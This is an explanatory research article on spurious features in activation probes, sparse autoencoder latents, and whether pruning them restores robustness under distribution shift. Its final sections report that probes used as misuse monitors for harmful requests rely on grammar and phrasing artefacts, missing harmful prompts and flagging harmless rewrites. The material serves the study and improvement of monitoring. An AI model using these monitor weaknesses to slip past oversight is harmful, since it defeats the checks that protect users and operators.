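# Spurious latent features in probes, and whether pruning them improves robustness to distribution shift

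## Probes, latent features and distribution shift

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a label from the internal activations of a larger neural network. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries, and Google runs them on its Gemini models to monitor for misuse with little compute. If texts with one label tend to be longer or to end in a full stop, a probe may score well by detecting length or full stops, and its accuracy then falls on data without that pattern. One proposed fix uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components a person can inspect. Researchers find the components that track the misleading pattern and delete them, which is called pruning or ablation.

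### Activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector, x, for every token. This is a list of numbers that depends on that token and the ones before it. A single entry seldom means much by itself. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The useful information is mostly in weighted combinations of entries, and training a probe amounts to searching for one such combination.

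To train one, a researcher collects texts with a yes-or-no label, runs the model on each, saves x and fits

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here w holds one weight per entry of x, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability p. Fitting chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which adds −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one, so confident mistakes increase it the most. The probe flags the text if p exceeds a threshold. Each token in a text has its own activation vector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token's vector, because by then the model has processed the whole text. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* averages the scores of all tokens. In both cases, a probe that works on x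 itself is called a dense probe.

Probes are appealing as monitors because they cost little to run, since the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and achieved accuracy comparable to that of a full language model used as the classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

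A high score on held-out data from the same source shows only that a weighted sum of activations can recover the label on texts like those in training. The probe may rely on the concept the label names or on something that merely accompanies it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests had partly learned to detect alarming language. They clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

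### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Spurious features are hard to find by inspecting a dense probe, because its weight vector w blends everything that helped in training into one direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a finer breakdown. It is based on the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, which works because only a few features are present at any one time. The list of directions, or dictionary, therefore needs more entries than the activation vector has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons.

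The computation has two steps. An encoder maps x to a long vector z,

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most entries of z come out as zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, and zᵢ is the activation of latent i on this input. A decoder then rebuilds the vector. Every latent has a fixed direction dᵢ of length one, and the reconstruction is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its activation:

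x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ.

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activation, Σᵢ|zᵢ|, which encourages the autoencoder to represent each vector with few latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few activations. Training uses no labels, and the objective does not require a latent to correspond to a concept that people have a word for, though many seem to.

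The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, so x = x̂ + ε, where ε is the error. In the autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits* on Pythia-70M, a small open model, ε accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance of x. The error has no latents or descriptions, but a dense probe can still use it.

Labeling tens of thousands of latents by hand is impractical. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the standard automated procedure. Software collects the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model uses only this description to predict which unseen texts will activate the latent, and the description's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one latent with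 the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Descriptions can be wrong, but they make it feasible to examine a probe's inputs one at a time.

### Building a latent probe

A latent probe is a logistic regression on z instead of x, usually on a small part of z. Kantamneni and colleagues, who built such probes for 113 datasets, used a recipe with three steps:

1. Encode every training text, and for each latent take the absolute difference between its mean activation on positive examples (the set T₁) and on negative examples (T₀): Δᵢ = |mean of zᵢ over T₁ − mean of zᵢ over T₀|.
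2. Keep the k latents with the largest Δᵢ and discard the others. They set k at 16 for probes that a person could easily read and at 128 for accuracy.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those k activations with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the cross-entropy and tends to drive the weights of unhelpful latents to exactly zero.

The resulting probe is a short sum of terms, each with a weight and a written description. But the ranking in the first two steps uses only labels and activations, not what the latents mean. If most positive examples end in a full stop and most negatives do not, a latent for full stops gets a large Δᵢ and is included in the probe. A latent is spurious if, like this one, it predicts the label in training through an association that does not hold where the probe will be used.

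Latents can also be selected by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same kind of selection by mean activation to autoencoders whose core parts stayed frozen at random values. Probes on the single best latent from these autoencoders did about as well as probes on the best latent from fully trained ones, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will always contain some that happen to line up with a given concept. A latent probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its latents represent the concept, and someone has to inspect the latents to check.

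### Two kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training set, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Out-of-distribution data can differ from the training data in ways that affect a probe quite differently.

In one test, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room", then tested it on French translations. Translation changed the inputs but not the task or the correct answers. Marks and colleagues tested a different kind of shift, using professional biographies and the task of telling professors from nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The test biographies were in the same language and style, but included equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so gender no longer predicted the label.

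Machine-learning papers often distinguish types of shift by which probability distribution changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), covariate shift, and a change in the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), semantic shift. The French test is plainly covariate shift. The biographies are harder to classify. A given biography has the same correct label in both sets, so if x stands for the whole text, p(y|x) is unchanged. But if a stands for gender alone, p(y|a) does change. The probability that a man in the data is a professor falls from 1 in training to one half in the test, so a probe that relies on gender is using a relationship that no longer holds.

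This matters for pruning because different latents cause the probe's errors under each shift. A latent for female pronouns still detects them in the balanced set, but the probe should not have given it weight. A latent for "living room" was the right one to use, but it may not activate on French text. If so, it is a non-transferring latent, meaning that it tracks the target concept in the training data but not in the shifted data.

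Outside controlled tests, it can be hard to tell which has happened. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when training and test data matched, but the separation largely collapsed when the training data came from a different task. Linear probes trained and tested within each distribution still did well, so the information was still linearly decodable after the shift but its relation to the activations had changed, a pattern that either kind of latent could produce.

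### Scores

Most of the results on latent probes use AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes. But it can make monitors look slightly better than they are, because a probe can rank new data as well as before and still flag far too many texts at its old threshold.

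When the spurious attribute is known, worst-group accuracy is more informative than average accuracy. It is the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute that the classifier handles worst. On the balanced biographies, a classifier that uses only gender gets every male professor and female nurse right and every male nurse and female professor wrong, so its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on the biased set was fairly close to this, with an average accuracy of 61.9% on the balanced set and 24.4% in its worst group.

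To judge a repair one also needs to know how much there was to repair. The share of the gap recovered is

(pruned score − unpruned score) / (reference score − unpruned score),

with every score except possibly the reference taken on the shifted data. Zero means that pruning gained nothing, 1 that it closed the gap, and a negative number that it did harm.

The share of the gap that pruning recovers depends on the reference score. One option is the score of a probe trained on unbiased data, called an oracle, which averaged 93.0% on the biographies, with 91.9% in its worst group. The other is the original probe's in-distribution score, which doesn't require training an oracle. This is usually a stricter standard, because the new data may simply be harder and the artefact may have inflated the in-distribution score. If pruning raises a probe's score on shifted data from 0.60 to 0.66, it recovers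 30% of the gap to an oracle at 0.80, but only 17% of the gap to an in-distribution score of 0.96.

A high share indicates that pruning worked for a particular probe, but it is not a reliable measure of the autoencoder's quality. Chanin tested a benchmark based on the oracle version of this ratio on synthetic data with known features. A dictionary containing the exact true features scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

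### The argument for pruning

Most methods for dealing with spurious correlations need some labelled data in which the correlation does not hold. Marks and colleagues considered cases where no such data exists, for instance because the examples of each class come from a different source. If gender and profession coincide perfectly in the training set, no statistic computed from its labels can determine which of the two the probe should use, but a person can decide by reading descriptions of the latents. In their view, a signal is a problem if nobody intended the probe to use it, however well it predicts, so identifying such signals requires judging what they mean.

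To prune, the researcher removes the latents judged spurious from the probe's input, or subtracts their contributions zᵢdᵢ from the activations, and may then retrain the probe on what remains. This makes the probe robust only if four conditions hold.

1. **Probes fail on new data because of spurious latents.** There is suggestive evidence for this from dense probes. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency met texts from a different source, and attributes it to spurious correlations with language and topic. A drop by itself would look the same if sound latents had stopped working.

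2. **People or models can recognise those latents.** The judge has only descriptions and example texts to go on, and also needs some idea of what the new data will be like. A latent for dates may be an accident of the dataset in one task and perfectly good evidence in another.

3. **Deleting them removes the information.** Other latents may carry traces of the same attribute. So may the reconstruction error ε, which stays in place when someone subtracts latents from x and hands the result to a dense probe.

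4. **The remaining latents still work on the new data.** Deletion adds nothing to a probe. If the latents for the concept itself are non-transferring, taking away their spurious neighbours leaves the probe with clean inputs that no longer track anything. Kantamneni and colleagues accordingly treated spurious latents and non-transferring ones as two separate hypotheses about why their latent probes failed under shift, and used pruning to test between them.

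## What makes a latent spurious and how it raises probe accuracy

A latent is spurious if its association with the label in the training data doesn't hold where the probe will be used. Whether a latent is spurious therefore depends on the label and on two distributions, P for the training texts and Q for the later ones. A latent with the same activations can be spurious for one label but not another, or on one company's email but not another's.

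A standard example, described in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023), is an image classifier for cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows on green pasture and camels in deserts, so the background predicts the animal in those pictures but not in pictures taken in other settings. A definition of spurious features has to limit which shifts count, because almost any association fails on some invented dataset. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) restricts the term to associations that fail under natural shifts, meaning those found in passively collected data. A green stop sign would be an unnatural shift, so the possibility of one doesn't make red a spurious feature of stop signs.

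Changing the label can be enough to make a spurious latent a sound one. In the biographies that Marks and colleagues used, a latent for female pronouns is spurious for a probe meant to tell professors from nurses. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a benchmark built on the same biographies, and one step of that benchmark is to train a probe on gender, for which the pronoun latent is the right input. The benchmark also contains Amazon reviews, with product category as the intended label and sentiment as the spurious one. Many people train classifiers to detect sentiment in reviews, and they would want these roles reversed.

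### Rival definitions

Other definitions leave Q out. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from the statistician's phrase "correlations that do not imply causation", meaning that the link is coincidental or due to an outside variable. This works poorly for text, because hardly any cue in a text causes its label. A message is spam because of its sender's purpose, which also shapes the wording. A strict causal test would therefore reject good evidence as well as spurious cues.

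*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* instead calls a feature spurious if it correlates with the target in training but is not inherently relevant to the problem. This definition is much more practical because a person can judge relevance without seeing Q. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that the ideal distribution, the one a model should do well on, is not accessible in practice. Anyone who prunes latents by reading their descriptions is therefore using relevance as a proxy for comparing P and Q. This proxy can fail in both directions, because an irrelevant cue may persist for years and a relevant one may soon disappear.

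A spurious latent does no harm unless the probe gives it weight. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) says that spurious features are difficult to define properly. It calls a feature spurious only if the classifier has picked it up, and harmful only if it can trigger a class by itself when the object is missing from the picture. *Spawrious* (2023) adopts the same distinction and notes that people rely on context too. Whether a feature does harm can also depend on the type of model. In an example from *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), every even digit in the training images has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. An ordinary neural network, which is sensitive to location, learns the patch and does badly once the patch's position is random. The patch is harmless for Deep Sets, an architecture that ignores position.

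### Latents that only look spurious

A latent's own AUC drops on the new data whether it is spurious, like the one for female pronouns, or non-transferring, like the one for "living room" on French text, so the drop alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, researchers can check whether the latent still responds to the attribute it tracked in training, but this requires labels for that attribute on the shifted data.

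A latent that stops firing adds zero to every score, so deleting it doesn't change how the probe ranks texts. A spurious latent keeps firing and adds its weight to the scores of the wrong texts.

A useful latent can look spurious because its description is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picks out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted that description would delete the probe's best input. A wrong description can also hide a spurious latent. They found another latent, described as responding to statistical or numerical data, that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It was a spurious input to a probe for machine-written text, but a judge checking descriptions for punctuation would have had no reason to suspect it.

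Some latents capture evidence that is valid but that nobody thought of beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues sorted some of their best single latents into groups, and the "clever" group contains latents of this kind. One, for conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, identifies fake news with an AUC of 0.968. That seems reasonable, though a probe built on it would presumably also flag honest reporting about conspiracy theories. The sorting is debatable. For example, they list a latent for questions that begin with "Why?" as potentially spurious. It identifies questions about causes with an AUC of 0.947, but "why" is the most ordinary way to ask about a cause, so the association seems unlikely to break on new questions in English.

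The spam probe is harder to judge. One latent separates spam from ordinary messages with an AUC of 0.907, and its description mentions keywords and phrases related to text messaging. Kantamneni and colleagues count it as clever. Every message in the dataset is a text message, so the format cannot separate the classes. The latent more likely responds to talk *about* texting, such as an instruction to send a keyword to some number, which friends rarely write to one another. A judge who knew only the task and the description might prune the latent, wrongly guessing that the spam came from phones and everything else from email.

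If spam text messages often ask the reader to text a number, a latent that fires on mentions of texting is good evidence for a filter that will run on other text messages. The association may disappear on email, where spam can ask for a click instead. It might reverse in a phone company's support inbox, because honest customers there often write about text messages. Deciding whether to prune the latent therefore requires knowing where the probe will be used, not just inspecting the latent or its description.

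Negation is hard to classify as spurious because it sometimes determines the correct label. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. About 76% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word are contradictions, according to the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026). Researchers therefore treat negation as the dataset's standard spurious attribute. Yet "The man is not asleep" contradicts "The man is asleep" only because of the word "not".

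*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates such cases with two causal quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone removed the feature, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Negation is often necessary and seldom sufficient, while a full stop at the end of a text is normally neither. The probe therefore loses nothing it needs when the full-stop latent is pruned, but pruning a negation latent removes part of the meaning. The probe should instead have learned to give negation weight only in combination with other features. Measuring the two quantities takes a lot of work because someone has to edit the texts and read the results.

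### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a probe on two latents to find complaints among customer messages, using equal numbers of complaints and other messages. Most of the complaints came through a web form that adds a final full stop, and most of the other messages came through a chat window that doesn't. The core latent responds to expressions of dissatisfaction and agrees with the label on 85% of messages. The full-stop latent agrees with the label on 95%. Each latent is +1 when it indicates a complaint and −1 when it doesn't, and within each class the two latents' errors are independent.

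Under these assumptions the best logistic regression is known exactly. A signal that is right with probability q multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q) when it points to a complaint and divides them by the same factor when it doesn't. Its weight is the logarithm of that factor:

core latent: log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73

full-stop latent: log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

If both latents indicate a complaint, the sum is 4.68 and the probe gives a probability of 99%. If they disagree, the full-stop latent outweighs the core latent by 1.21, and the probe predicts the class the full-stop latent indicates with a probability of 77%. The probe's yes-or-no prediction therefore always matches the full-stop latent, and its training accuracy is 95%. The core latent never changes a prediction, but it has a substantial positive weight, so a researcher looking only at the weights could easily conclude that the probe uses both.

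Pruning the full-stop latent leaves a probe that always follows the core latent. Whether that helps depends on what happens to the two latents on the new messages.

| On the new messages | Full-stop latent right | Core latent right | Unpruned probe | Pruned probe | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The association disappears | 50% | 85% | 50% | 85% | +35 points |
| It disappears and the core latent weakens | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
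| The association persists | 95% | 85% | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| The association reverses | 5% | 85% | 5% | 85% | +80 points |

The association disappears if, say, the company moves all its customers to the chat window, where full stops are a matter of personal preference. The core latent might weaken too if the new customers complain in a style it seldom detects. The core latent is then partly non-transferring, and pruning can do little because the probe has little left to rely on. If the web form stays in use, the full-stop latent isn't spurious for this Q, and deleting it lowers accuracy by 10 points. *Spawrious* tests image classifiers on reversed correlations, the harshest of the four cases.

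With these two latents, the effect of pruning is the core latent's accuracy on the new data minus the full-stop latent's. An association can therefore weaken considerably before pruning improves accuracy. If the full-stop latent's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the association would have weakened, but pruning the latent would still lower accuracy.

The measured benefit of pruning also depends on the metric. When the association disappears, the unpruned probe's accuracy falls to chance, 50%, but its AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.675, because the core latent still ranks complaints above other messages when the full-stop latent gives the same answer for both. Pruning raises accuracy by 35 points, to 85%, but AUC by only 17.5 points, to 0.85. The choice of reference score matters even more. Relative to the in-distribution accuracy of 95%, pruning recovers 78% of the accuracy gap when only the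 association fails and 11% when the core latent weakens too. Relative to an oracle, a probe retrained on the new messages with the same two latents, pruning recovers the whole gap in both cases, because the oracle would reach only 85% and 55%.

How much damage a spurious latent does also depends on the other latents in the probe. Suppose the probe has a second core latent, also right 85% of the time and independent of the rest. When the two core latents agree, their combined weight of 3.47 exceeds the full-stop latent's 2.94, so the full-stop latent decides only the messages on which they disagree. If the association then disappears, the probe scores 85% with or without the full-stop latent, because accuracy on those messages is at chance either way. Pruning therefore gains nothing. Real latents for one concept probably tend to fail on the same texts, so a second core latent would protect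 the probe less than this example suggests. Still, this protection is one reason why a probe with many latents may gain little from pruning a spurious one.

### Why large features are cheap to use

In the example, the full-stop latent dominates because it is more accurate in training. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* describes this as the most common hypothesis about why models rely on spurious features: the features that stay predictive under shift predict the label only partly, or less well than the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues study another cause, which is that a probe relies more on features that vary a lot. This can happen even when the core feature predicts the label almost perfectly.

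Their argument concerns dense probes. Centre the activation vectors so that their mean is zero, and write the labels as yᵢ = +1 or −1. The covariance matrix of the activations has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on, and each eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the activations along uₖ. With thousands of entries in each vector and perhaps a thousand texts, some weight vector usually classifies every training text correctly, and then infinitely many do. Logistic regression with a vanishingly small penalty on ‖w‖² settles on the direction of one of them, the max-margin classifier. It solves

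minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

In words, it takes the shortest weight vector that still gives every training text a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Now rescale every direction to have variance one. Replace the coordinate uₖ · x by sₖ = (uₖ · x)/√λₖ, and the weight uₖ · w by vₖ = √λₖ(uₖ · w). These are the whitened coordinates. The factors of √λₖ cancel in the score, so for the training texts w · x = Σₖ vₖsₖ, and vₖ measures how strongly the score depends on direction k for a typical text. In the quantity to minimise, they do not cancel:

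‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

Each unit of vₖ² adds 1/λₖ to the sum being minimised. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, their variances are 100 and 1, so relying on the first direction to the same extent adds a hundredth as much. The constraints require only correct scores, so the minimisation will shift reliance toward the high-variance direction wherever they allow it. With a fixed penalty τ instead of a vanishing one, the loss includes the term τΣₖvₖ²/λₖ, which tends to shift reliance the same way.

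An L1 penalty similarly biases a latent probe toward latents with large activations, unless the researcher rescales the latents first. The penalty grows with |wᵢ|, and a latent whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. Selecting latents by their mean difference Δᵢ before fitting also favours large activations.

This preference for large features becomes a bias toward spurious ones only if spurious features tend to be large, and the evidence on that is mixed. Darbinyan and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background is the spurious attribute. A linear classifier on activations from ResNet-50, a standard image network, had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. When they kept only the 20 directions of greatest variance, it fell to 51.3%, which suggests that the background takes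 up much of that variance. On MultiNLI, by contrast, Holstege and colleagues could make a probe rely on smaller features without significantly changing its worst-group accuracy. They suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and they list the assumption that large features are spurious as a limitation of their approach.

### Synthetic data with core, spurious and noise coordinates

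To isolate the effect of size, Holstege and colleagues generate artificial data, following a recipe from earlier work. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and a spurious attribute a that equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.5 in the test data. Its input vector has three parts:

- a core coordinate, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 0.1;
- a spurious coordinate, drawn in the same way around a and then multiplied by 5;
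- q noise coordinates, unrelated to anything, whose squared values add up to 400 on average.

The core coordinate separates the classes almost without error, while the spurious one is wrong for about a tenth of the examples. A probe optimized only for accuracy would not use the spurious coordinate, but ordinary logistic regression relies heavily on it when q is large.

The noise lets the probe memorise exceptions one at a time. In a space with many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so a small weight along one example's noise vector changes that example's score and hardly affects the others. To estimate roughly what the probe gains by memorising, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 100 of them exceptions, and ignore the small spread of the core and spurious coordinates. Suppose also that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and equally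 long, a simplification that *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) also makes in its proof sketches. Raising one example's score by m then adds m²/400 to ‖w‖².

- With the core coordinate alone, the weight is 1 and ‖w‖² is 1.
- With the spurious coordinate alone, a weight of 0.2 is enough and costs 0.04. The 100 exceptions come out at −1, and lifting each of them by 2 costs another 1.00, for a total of 1.04.
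- With half the score from each, the two weights cost 0.25 and 0.01. The exceptions come out at 0, and lifting each of them by 1 costs 0.25. The total is 0.51.

The mixture therefore has about half the norm penalty of the solution that uses only the core feature, and the max-margin classifier lands close to it. This classifier gets every training example right. On new data the memorised noise doesn't help, and in the exceptions, where a and y disagree, the core and spurious parts roughly cancel, so accuracy is near chance. If the spurious coordinate were no larger than the core one, the lowest-penalty mixture would draw two thirds of the score from the core coordinate, and it would classify the exceptions correctly even without the noise.

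*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reaches a similar conclusion for a version of the data in which the core feature is also unreliable. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority of examples where that feature doesn't match the label, while a model that doesn't use it has to memorise a constant fraction of the whole training set. When the mismatched examples are rare, the second model needs a weight vector with a larger norm.

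In the simulations of Holstege and colleagues, the probe fails on the shifted data as q grows and there are enough noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. Whitening, which rescales the data as in the derivation above, largely removes the problem. For their parameters, their large-sample formula for the case with more noise coordinates than examples gives a whitened probe that multiplies the core signal by about 0.97 and the spurious signal, measured before the multiplication by 5, by about 0.02. Whitening does not change how well the spurious attribute predicts the label, so the probe must have relied on it because of its size.

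Memorisation makes spurious features harder to find. The exceptions to a shortcut are the examples that would reveal it, and a dense probe that has memorised them makes no errors in training. A latent probe with 16 inputs has far less capacity to memorise, so most exceptions remain as training errors that a researcher can read, like the 5% in the complaints example.

### Feature strength

When the training data contain no exceptions, either feature gives the same training accuracy, and the probe's reliance on each depends almost entirely on how much that feature changes the activations. Suppose that every positive training text is Spanish code and every negative one is English prose. Let δ_L be the average change in the activation vector when the language goes from English to Spanish, and δ_C the average change when the content goes from prose to code. If the two changes add, the difference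 between the class means is δ_L + δ_C, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction.

Now give this probe a passage of Spanish prose. Measured from the midpoint between the two classes, its average activation is ½(δ_L − δ_C), so its score is

½(δ_L − δ_C) · (δ_L + δ_C) = ½(‖δ_L‖² − ‖δ_C‖²).

When two features favor different labels, the cross terms cancel, and the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. Each feature's strength is half the squared length of its mean activation difference, and subtracting one strength from the other shows which feature the probe follows. This agrees with the eigenvalue argument, because a feature present in half of the texts contributes ‖δ‖²/4 to the variance along its own direction.

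Experiments with 37 text features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, fit this account well. Each probe was trained on texts in which two features always occurred together, then classified texts that contained only one of them. A single strength per feature, estimated without data from the pair being predicted, predicted which feature the probe would rely on in 96.5% of cases. These strengths rose with the mean activation difference. A person designed the experiments, but AI tools did much of the work of running them and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

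Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. A probe for lies is therefore at particular risk of detecting something else if the lies in its training set also share a language, tone or layout. Making the lies more blatant did not solve this problem. Across the features whose intensity could vary, exaggerating the weaker feature shifted the probe's log-odds by about 0.2 on average, while the stronger feature was typically ahead by 5 to 20.

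## Evidence that trained probes rely on dataset artefacts

Pruning can work only if probes fail on new data because of spurious latents, and a fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish that. Better evidence is an artefact in the training texts that the probe can be shown to respond to. It is better still if changing only the artefact changes the probe's output.

### Artefacts found by inspecting latents

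Kantamneni and colleagues looked for artefacts by finding the single latent that best predicts the label in each of their datasets. In AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, the same latent was the best predictor for three of the topics, with AUCs of 0.988 to 0.991. Its automatic description mentions mathematical and programming notation, which has little to do with the news. The latent also scored 1.000 on a task of identifying short texts, so the researchers concluded that it separates the articles by length.

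The topics themselves probably don't explain the three high scores either. A probe with one input can only rank texts by how strongly that latent fires. If one topic ranks highest and another lowest, a third has to fall in between. If each test had compared one topic with an equal mix of the other three, the third topic's AUC could have reached only about 0.67. The high scores therefore probably depend on how the positive and negative examples were chosen or processed. Cutting all the texts to the same length and rerunning the probes would directly test the length explanation.

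Kantamneni and colleagues traced another artefact to the texts themselves, in a task that involved distinguishing ChatGPT-3.5's writing from people's. The punctuation latent described earlier reached an AUC of 0.82 on its own. They counted the final tokens, which are the only tokens their probes use, and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often in a space.

They also found the punctuation artefact without using latents, by running a dense probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other text. Most of the ten highest-scoring tokens contained a full stop. This suggests that the dense probe had also learned to respond to punctuation, but it doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy came from doing so. The probe's AUC was 0.975, far above that of the punctuation latent, so it must have used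 other information as well, which could be real differences in style or more artefacts.

In the check on the Pile, the probe gave its highest score to the marker that opens every text. That marker has nothing to do with who wrote the text, so some tokens may get extreme scores from almost any probe. The check would be more convincing with a comparison to a probe for an unrelated label on the same tokens, which would show how much of the response to punctuation is specific to this task.

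The evidence from the headline datasets is less clear. A latent described as responding to strings of numbers identifies headlines published during the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78, and one for dates and percentages reaches 0.81 on a similar task for Trump. Kantamneni and colleagues call both latents potentially spurious, but they base this only on the latents' descriptions. A newspaper's habits can change over a decade, so numbers might be a real, if unexpected, sign of when it published a headline.

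Labels can also contain artefacts. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of these sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. When they scored several probes against the votes, a single latent for ungrammatical text did about as well overall as a dense probe, but considerably better on the sentences with disputed labels. The dense probe apparently learned some of the dataset's mistakes along with the grammar. The votes are also imperfect, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

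### Probes for harmful requests on new datasets

Inspection can show that an artefact exists, but not how badly a probe does without it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the dataset to measure this for probes that detect harmful requests. They trained support vector machines, another simple kind of classifier, on the last token's activations from seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with a separate probe for each, making 14 probes in all. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources was above 98%.

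The new test sets were Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. Wang and colleagues summarise the falls in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but the falls were much larger on the harmful sets. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, where no probe caught even half of the requests.

Each test set contains only one class, so these accuracies depend on the threshold. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless prompts. The probe trained on Gemma-3-27B's activations with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, which is worse than chance at that threshold. A drop in every score on the new data would not explain these results, because the probes would then have missed harmful requests but also passed nearly all the harmless ones.

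A difference in grammar might explain this. Alpaca consists largely of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions. A probe trained on the two could do very well by distinguishing questions from instructions. It would then classify the requests in AdvBench, which are mostly phrased as instructions, as harmless and flag some of the ordinary questions in Dolly. This explanation is a conjecture. Other artefacts in the training data could also explain the fall in accuracy, and identifying the cause would require further tests.

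### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences, on the same prompts. These were between 84% and 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, and mostly above 95%. In three of the models, probes on the first layer, where little processing has taken place, also reached 94% to 98%. So surface cues are enough to do well on these datasets, but this doesn't prove that the original probes used them.

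A more direct test used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts, replacing the harmful content but keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The rewritten prompts were harmless, but probes trained with the original prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of them as harmful. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions without changing their meaning. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and that row's harmful set.

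| Model | Harmful set | Original test prompts | Harmless version, same phrasing | Harmless version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

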